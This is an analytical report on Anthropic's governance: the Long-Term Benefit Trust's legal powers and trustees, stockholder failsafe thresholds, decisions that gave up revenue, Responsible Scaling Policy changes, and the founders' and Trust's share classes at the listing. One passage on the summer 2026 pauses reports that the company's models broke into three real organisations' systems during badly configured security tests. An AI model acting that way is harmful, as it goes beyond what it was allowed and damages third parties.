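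The Class T stock, a single share by the time of the listing, lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Fried and Reiter report that it pays no dividends and nothing if the company is wound up. According to Anthropic's July 2026 announcement of a new trustee, the trustees hold no other equity in the company, which pays them only for their time. They therefore have no shares that could lose value if they vote to replace a director.

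The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, and its purpose copies the company's own three-part balance, which includes the financial interests of stockholders. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees never have to ignore profit and could always put it first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore profit on questions of safety. A trustee could accept or oppose a hasty release and still be acting within the Trust's purpose, so a great deal depends on who the trustees are.

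Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but according to Morley and colleagues, the trustees decide. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

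The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees would normally have a clear right to request safety test results.

Their right to advance notice is much narrower. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Anthropic must, for instance, give the trustees five calendar days' notice before it sells or transfers stock carrying at least half of the voting power. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a threshold of 2%. The notice provisions concern major corporate transactions, so releasing a new model would not seem to trigger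 them. Fried and Reiter describe no trustee veto over such transactions either, although they list a Trust veto over changes to the public benefit in their table comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

The charter does protect the Trust's appointees from being outvoted by newly added directors. The company needs the trustees' consent to change the size of the board, unless the Trust elects at least half of any new directors. Anthropic's board later grew from five seats to seven, and the number the Trust can fill rose from three to four. That reduced its share from 60% to 57%, but additions made without the trustees' consent could never reduce it to half.

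### The timetable and the empty seats

The number of directors the Trust could choose was to grow in stages, from one of five to two and then three. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Large investments, mainly from Amazon and Google, brought the dates forward. The Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, two and a half years before the deadline.

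The trustees had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. On 14 April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) called this the tipping point. The majority came 17 months after the Trust had gained the right to elect one.

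Even then, one of the four was a company insider. Fried and Reiter list them as Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. It is unclear when her seat began to count as one of the Trust's. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in 2026. Certain holders of preferred stock (the kind that venture investors usually buy) elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the firm that led the Series C round. So only three of the seven directors were outsiders chosen by the Trust, too few to outvote the other four.

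The Trust also had trouble keeping its own seats full. These are its known trustees up to the listing:

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | By April 2024 |
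| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the Supreme Court of California | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
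| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

Going by these dates, the Trust never had more than four trustees at once after December 2023. It had only three when it gained the right to elect most of the board. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had been appointed and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, which took the number from four back to three. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the last appointment less than a month before the listing.

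Critics often complain that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Christiano was a leading researcher in the field, but he resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute, and none of the later trustees made a career in AI safety. Some observers worry about this more than about any limit on the Trust's legal powers. The trustees do not test models themselves, and experience of running institutions may help them choose good directors. Fontaine's knowledge of national security is also relevant to some of the worst potential misuses of AI. But trustees who can't judge a test result depend on others, often people at Anthropic, to tell them when to worry. They could use their right to request resources to get independent advice, but they would first have to recognize that they needed it.

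Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, probably knew more about AI policy than most trustees. In August 2026 he left the Trust for a job at Anthropic, the company announced. His move shows a gap in the rule against financial interests, which covers what trustees own while they serve but evidently doesn't stop them from working for Anthropic afterwards. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid opposing management, though the move doesn't show that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee.

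### What trustees can do about a release

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory is Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Management plans to release a model on Monday, but the trustees believe it needs six more months of testing.

The trustees can ask for the test results and tell the board and management what they think, since their role includes advising on critical decisions, but nobody has to follow their advice. They can't order a pause, and they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, based on the prospectus. They can only choose directors who might do these things.

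So they turn to the board. Four votes out of seven would normally be enough to delay the release, and the Trust has appointed four directors. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan agree to wait, but Daniela Amodei, who helped plan the release, sides with the other three. The release goes ahead by four votes to three.

The trustees could now remove her from the board. Fried and Reiter read the charter as letting the Trust dismiss its appointees at any time, with or without a reason, though they warn that the unpublished Trust Agreement might restrict this. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, and Delaware law generally allows stockholders to act by written consent without a meeting, so the removal might take only a day.

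Removing her would not be enough, because the vote would then be three to three. Under the March 2025 version of the charter, the chief executive gets a second vote if the board ties, unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, Dario Amodei could break the tie in favour of the release. The trustees would need a replacement who could start at once and would vote for a delay after studying the evidence. The new director would owe the same duties as the others, including considering stockholders' financial interests, and couldn't simply follow the trustees' orders. An emergency appointment would presumably take less time than the search that led to Kreps, but the model would probably be on sale before the new director joined.

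With a fourth vote the board could withdraw the model, and perhaps also dismiss the chief executive. But an investors' rights clause in the charter may require some decisions to be approved by either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. Those decisions are listed in a separate, unpublished agreement with investors. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the Trust's appointees would need either Razavi or a fifth vote. Their majority on the smaller board, three of five, would also have fallen short, at 60%. If the list includes dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's appointees couldn't do it alone. Fried and Reiter note that in theory the clause could leave the Trust's majority able to block major decisions but not to make them. That would matter here because blocking the release would be much easier than replacing the chief executive who wants it.

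The Trust would thus struggle to stop a single hurried release against the founders' wishes. It has a better chance of influencing later releases, because both management and the directors appointed by the Trust know that the trustees can replace those directors. If the trustees wait until the week of a release to find out what their directors think, it is probably too late to influence that release.

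### The argument that the Trust is powerless

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. In 2023 the lawyers and Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise over time, but neither disclosed its size.

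Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic would gain by publishing the terms if they were strong, so its secrecy suggested that they were weak. He worried that a handful of profit-seeking investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach the threshold. Trustees who expected to lose their powers might comply with these investors' wishes before the failsafe was used. He also worried that the company and its long-standing large stockholders could control the Trust through their right to enforce it.

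Readers who replied to him disputed the word "powerless" and the inference from secrecy. One argued that a power with legal and political limits is still a power, and that the word would fit only if investors could easily overrule the Trust, for example by a simple majority, which he thought was less than 5% likely. When another reader brought up the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the first reader answered that it might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and that prediction markets had doubted Altman's return for much of that week. A third objected that the markets' doubts reflected only what traders didn't know, and that the board might have been bound to lose from the start.

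A reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the Trust's strength from nervous investors, which is at least plausible. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he assured them that it couldn't. A company in that position has reason to play down its trustees' power to investors and to play it up to people who care about safety, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

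### What the charter revealed

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in June 2024 settled part of the argument. It gave stockholders two ways to approve a change to the Trust's powers, with thresholds that rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority:

| | Approval by separate groups | Approval by all voting stock |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% |
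| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% |

Non-voting shares do not count toward the failsafe's thresholds, and it later became public that Amazon and Google hold only such shares, so the investors Stein-Perlman had feared most had no direct say in the failsafe. He found no major fault in the document, and after studying who owned what, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". Someone also told him that the enforcement provision was normal for Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the Trust's rules, but he had not verified this.

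The thresholds gave the founders a large say in any decision. Fried and Reiter cite press estimates from February 2026 that each of the seven founders held about $7 billion of a company worth $380 billion, which gave them 12.9% together. Holders of more than 15% of the votes can block a change that requires 85%. If the founders' shares all carried ordinary votes, they would have more than 15% of the votes once non-voting shares made up more than about 14% of the company. The route through separate groups also required 75% of the founders' own voting stock. If the founders had equal holdings, six of the seven would have to agree, so any two could block the change.

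If the founders had backed the trustees in a dispute, investors probably couldn't have used the failsafe. But founders who want to delay a model can do it themselves, since they run the company. The trustees matter most when they want a delay and the founders don't, and then the founders could vote with the investors. Other stockholders could still have refused to join them. Investors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, and the route through separate groups needed the support of half the Series A stock. The Trust was therefore fairly safe from investors alone, but much less so if the founders joined them.

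On Stein-Perlman's reading, the charter also required stockholders to get approval from 75% of the board before changing its provisions on the Trust. On a board of seven that is six directors, so two of the Trust's appointees could block an amendment, even though the failsafe was meant to work without the trustees' consent. Stockholders might avoid this problem by changing the Trust Agreement instead, for example its rules on who may be a trustee. Morley and colleagues say that all the documents use one harmonised amendment process, but Anthropic had not published the agreement. Stein-Perlman asked the company to release it, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it and report any serious concerns. Fried and Reiter, writing two years later, still described the required supermajority as unspecified.

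### Why the designers wanted a failsafe

Anthropic had defended the failsafe in 2023, before this criticism. It called the Trust an experiment, admitted that people rarely get such things right at the first attempt, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. It said the thresholds would rise because the company would gain experience and have less need to correct mistakes, and because more powerful AI would make it more important that nobody could easily undo the arrangement.

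This is a reasonable answer to the charge that any failsafe makes the Trust a sham. Trustees whom nobody can remove may also turn out badly, and Stein-Perlman himself did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. The argument is weaker for the period before November 2025. For a year the trustees had the right to elect a majority of directors while stockholders could still take that right away at the lower thresholds, and for most of that year the Trust had not filled its seats. The designers therefore saw little of how a Trust majority behaves before it became harder to correct.

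Fried and Reiter see the failsafe as the most important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. They are confident that it makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, because trustees and the directors they choose will fear dismissal and avoid provoking a large majority of stockholders. They can't say whether it explains why Anthropic has had no such crisis, because the company is young, its leaders and trustees may get along, and its trustees also have less power than OpenAI's board in other ways.

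The same fear weakens the trustees. Fried and Reiter accept this but expect the damage to be limited in a real emergency. If humanity were actually in danger, they argue, investors would be unlikely to object strongly to a delay, and those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Investors would be more likely to act against trustees who were plainly unreasonable. This seems right when everyone can see the danger. In the hypothetical laboratory, though, the six-month delay is meant to find out how great the danger is. Investors who expect to lose $1 billion could honestly consider that delay unreasonable, and the trustees would have no proof of the danger until the tests were finished.

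## Decisions at Anthropic that gave up revenue, and who made them

Anthropic's founders and trustees have never fought publicly over a release, so nobody has seen how such a dispute would end. The company has, however, turned away or put off business several times since September 2025. These are the main cases:

| Date | Decision | Published cost | Who apparently decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stop selling to Chinese-controlled companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an executive | Management |
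| February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon two uses of Claude | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions in other sales, according to the finance chief | Management |
| April 2026 | Limit access to Claude Mythos Preview | None | Management, reportedly with the trustees' encouragement |
| Summer 2026 | Halt outside cyber evaluations and pause some training | None | Not disclosed |

Both estimates of lost sales came from Anthropic executives with some reason to make the losses sound large. One was explaining a matter of principle to a newspaper, and the other was asking a court for help.

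### Customers under Chinese control

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) excludes any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported region.

Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that their armed forces might use Claude. It also feared that these customers would train their own models on Claude's answers and then compete with American companies. This last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those American companies.

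An Anthropic executive gave the Financial Times an estimate of the revenue lost by banning Chinese-controlled firms, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it was $300 million a year, it was equal to about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, but less than half a percent of annualised revenue by the third quarter of 2026. However, if revenue from the excluded customers had grown as fast as revenue from the others, the ban would by then have been costing Anthropic more than $4 billion a year.

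The announcement does not mention the board or the Trust, and Semafor attributes the aim to Anthropic's leadership. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei announced the refusal himself. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

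The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no other AI company, not even a Chinese one, has faced equivalent sanctions. Anthropic sued, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

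This is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large loss. The Pentagon had threatened the label in advance, so the company's leaders knew that more than one contract was at stake. But the case differs from the hypothetical laboratory's because Anthropic didn't hold back a product, and it was willing to keep selling Claude to the military for other purposes. There is also no public sign that the board or the trustees made the decision.

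### Claude Mythos Preview and the models Anthropic did not build

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

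The decision not to release Mythos Preview widely is closer to the laboratory's choice, because a finished model existed and many more customers would have paid for it. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, but it was probably smaller than the demand for the model would suggest. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in 2026, and a wide release would have used capacity that was already earning money from other models.

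The trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction, which is the closest thing to evidence that they have influenced a release. The evidence is weak because management may already have wanted the restriction. It would be much stronger if the trustees had talked reluctant managers out of a general release.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters article on the draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview as an example of restricting a capability for safety. Anthropic also said in the draft that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, which it called commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. This second example is a less convincing sacrifice, because a company that can't meet demand for its main product has a good commercial reason not to start another one that needs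 a lot of computing power.

### The pauses of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

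Anthropic doesn't sell evaluations or training environments, so the pauses could reduce revenue only by making later models arrive late or perform worse. Revenue growth slowed that quarter, to 45% over three months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on other things, including unpopular Claude models, problems with data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI. Attributing any of it to the pauses would be a guess.

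The motive is also uncertain, since fear of lawsuits could explain these pauses as well as it explains OpenAI's that summer. Trust appointees held four of the seven board seats by then, so this is the only one of the four cases where they could in principle have outvoted the other directors. Anthropic has not said whether the board voted.

### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on 24 February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development and release. The policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. The first version, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards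 were ready.

The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

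Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused and others didn't, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The argument is plausible, but acting on it also benefits the company's revenue, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any costly precaution that rivals had not taken.

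The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

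Neither promise would help the hypothetical laboratory, because its model probably falls short of "highly capable" and it has a rival close behind that may be less careful. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that position. But a delay would cost the most revenue then, because customers could switch to the rival.

### Whether Anthropic consulted the Trust

Since 2023, changes to the policy have required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic presumably consulted the trustees about version 3.0, as required, but it has not published their advice. The trustees could not have vetoed the change, and Trust appointees were not yet a majority of the board that approved it. They became a majority seven weeks later, when Vas Narasimhan was appointed.

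The version that dropped the pledge also gave the trustees a new power to approve or reject some Risk Reports. Anthropic now publishes these reports every three to six months to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve the report and decide on any release, then inform the board and the Trust. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much the same danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

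Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model. If they conclude in their Risk Report that the danger is low, the trustees learn of the decision afterwards. If they admit that the danger is high but argue that waiting would achieve nothing because a rival is about to release a similar model, the trustees can refuse approval. So managers who want to avoid a refusal have a reason to describe the danger as low. They may also be able to release the model between reports, since Anthropic doesn't publish one for each release.

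Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trustees more powers on 29 April, two weeks after their appointees became a majority of the board. The trustees can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need their approval, and the company must brief them regularly. These changes would help trustees who can't judge a test result themselves. The board can remove these powers by rewriting the policy after consulting the trustees, although directors whom the trustees can dismiss may hesitate to do so.

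The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. OpenAI's safety committee can veto releases, but the policy doesn't give this committee that power.

### Was dropping the pledge a retreat?

The Center for AI Safety called the change part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

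Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to understate how much danger its models added. The old rules also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred a company that admits it may go ahead and explains why. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

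They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a long report that admits high risk and defends the release probably wouldn't. They suggested that Anthropic could have made other commitments without waiting for its rivals, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

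Their case for honesty is partly persuasive, because a pledge that management expects to escape gives little protection. But if the pledge was never going to prevent an Anthropic release, it also should not count as evidence that the company was willing to give up revenue before 2026.

### Three statements about slowing down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators without waiting for others.

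Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down on its own. He adds that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Such a warning helps protect the company if investors later complain, but it does not commit Anthropic to any delay.

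On the day of the listing, Amodei said in a message that Hindustan Times reproduced that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not "bend to either business or political pressure", and he made no exception for what competitors might do.

The essay and the prospectus are consistent with each other, but the listing-day pledge is hard to reconcile with either the prospectus or the scaling policy. One possible reconciliation is that a company might refuse to slow the whole frontier alone but always finish the tests on each of its own models. It could wait six months for test results and then go back to developing models as fast as before.

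Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's scaling policy conflict when tests fail to produce confidence in a model's safety. The pledge would require Anthropic to wait, but the policy allows it to go ahead with a model it considers dangerous if rivals' models make the added risk small enough. If the board and the Trust ever approve a Risk Report on those grounds, Anthropic will have broken the pledge while following its policy. Until then the conflict can stay hidden, partly because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

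The policy is a better guide than the pledge to what Anthropic will do, because it sets out procedures and specifies who must approve what. The pledge may still matter. Amodei, the chief executive, said he made it "unequivocally", so employees and journalists can quote it if he hurries a release.

### The structure or the founders

Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that the company will choose safety over making money (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). If he is right, that might be because of the company's structure or because its founders want to.

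Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled customers, refused the Pentagon and restricted Mythos Preview before Trust appointees held most of the board seats, which suggests that the founders, rather than the Trust, were responsible. In the first two cases, the public evidence also suggests that Amodei and his colleagues, who had left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, made the decisions. An ordinary company could have made the same decisions under the business judgment rule.

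The founders may also care less about revenue than most executives do. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, according to the Straits Times article. A founder with $7 billion of shares would keep $1.4 billion, so a decision that lowered the share price by 1% would cost that founder $14 million instead of $70 million. But the charities would lose the other $56 million, so a founder who cares about them still has a reason to want a high price.

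The structure could have influenced these decisions without anyone using its formal powers. The Trust had been entitled to elect most of the directors since November 2024, and managers may have avoided choices that would provoke it. Investors knew when they bought their shares that the company might put its mission first, which gave them less ground for complaint when it turned customers away. The structure may also have attracted employees who favour restraint and would object if the founders abandoned it. These effects are possible, but the public record would look much the same if the founders had acted only on their own beliefs.

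Two kinds of event would help distinguish between the explanations. Investors might try to reverse a costly decision and fail because of the structure, or the founders might want to release a model and the Trust's directors might stop them. Neither has happened in public. Version 3.0 comes closest to the second, because management wanted to loosen a safety commitment and met no visible resistance from the Trust or its directors. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and they had little power to stop it if they didn't.

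On this record, the founders' own preferences explain Anthropic's restraint so far better than its corporate structure does. The structure made that restraint somewhat easier and legally safer. It would matter on its own mainly if the founders changed their minds or left, and the decisions of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how it would perform then.

### Restraint that may have paid for itself

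Some of these decisions may have cost Anthropic nothing overall. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune that building safe AI leads to commercial success, because businesses want models they can understand and control. Within days of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The restricted release of Mythos Preview also introduced Anthropic's most powerful model to organisations that could become large customers.

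This makes the decisions weaker evidence of sacrifice, because an ordinary profit-seeking company might have done the same if its management expected to win more business than it lost. It doesn't prove that restraint was profitable, since people who download a free app may never pay, and Claude was growing quickly for other reasons, above all its popularity with programmers.

Revenue rose throughout, from about $1.5 billion in the quarter when Anthropic announced the China ban, as implied by the figures for 2025 and the following nine months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before the listing brought in more. A loss of $1 billion would have used up less than 1% of that.

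No decision has yet tested the structure against falling revenue. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's computing contracts would make that test harder. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic must pay regardless of how much capacity it uses. If the board delayed a model while sales were falling, the company would still owe that money and could no longer count on growth elsewhere in the business to cover the loss.

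## Anthropic's listing: what public shareholders can and cannot change

Anthropic's founders had no special votes when the company began preparing to list. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. It later published seven drafts. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the drafts and finds no founder share in the first. Under that draft, the Trust would have chosen most of the directors, and the founders would presumably have had only the votes attached to their ordinary shares.

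Anthropic's seven co-founders own roughly equal stakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that even their combined stake would have given them a limited voice once the public held shares. Before the public filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give them extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A later draft of the prospectus added the Class F share, through which the founders cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

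The Class F share is easier to defend in court because Anthropic described it on the cover of its prospectus before selling any shares to the public. New shareholders therefore can't easily claim that the founders took votes away from them. According to the Legal 500 newsletter, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, face a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to add such control seven years after listing. Meta faces a challenge in the same court over a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control.

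### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total on general matters while Class F exists | Full | Does not convert or expire |
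| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Expires when Class F does |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose | None | Expires some time after fewer than three founders remain |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
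| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no vote on general matters | None | Has no expiry date |

Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' votes, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however many other shares exist. When Amazon or Google sells Class N shares and they convert to Class A, the buyers gain votes only within the remaining 49.9%. Amazon's holding is also capped at 12% of the company, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which reviews the contracts attached to the prospectus.

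The founders' votes are now almost independent of how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. These figures imply a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own roughly a tenth. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. Lichtenberg adds that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did that, they would together own 0.2% of Anthropic and still control most shareholder decisions.

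### How the founders direct the Class F share

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not among them.

Each member has one vote on how to cast the 50.1% of votes, and a majority decides, so any four of the seven can direct all of them. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The chief executive can't control these votes alone. The founders may vote their own Class A shares as they please, even against Founder LLC's position.

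If no majority of founders can agree, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough Class A shares vote. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F share splits the same way and the merger passes. The founders' own Class A shares count towards that result, but they are a small part of the total. While the Class F share exists, public shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked like this, and one undecided founder can end the deadlock by joining either side.

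The share has no fixed end date. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The whole process takes about a year and a half. According to Libnanews, other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

When only three founders remain, two of them can control 50.1% of the votes, even though the prospectus justifies that share by citing the qualities of seven people.

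### Who fills the board

The Trust's Class T share elects a majority of the directors. All voting stockholders vote on the rest, but the founders control the outcome. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the Trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director. On a board of seven, the Trust has four seats and the founders have three. Venture investors used to fill one seat through their preferred stock, but they have no seat of their own in the listed company.

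The board's membership had changed since Fried and Reiter wrote about it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from 7 October, lists both Amodeis as directors elected by common stockholders and Yasmin Razavi as the director elected by preferred stockholders. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the Trust's four seats, and the fourth was vacant. Daniela Amodei therefore no longer held a Trust seat, which made the Trust's appointees more independent of the founders than before. But because of the vacancy, they were only half of the six directors in place.

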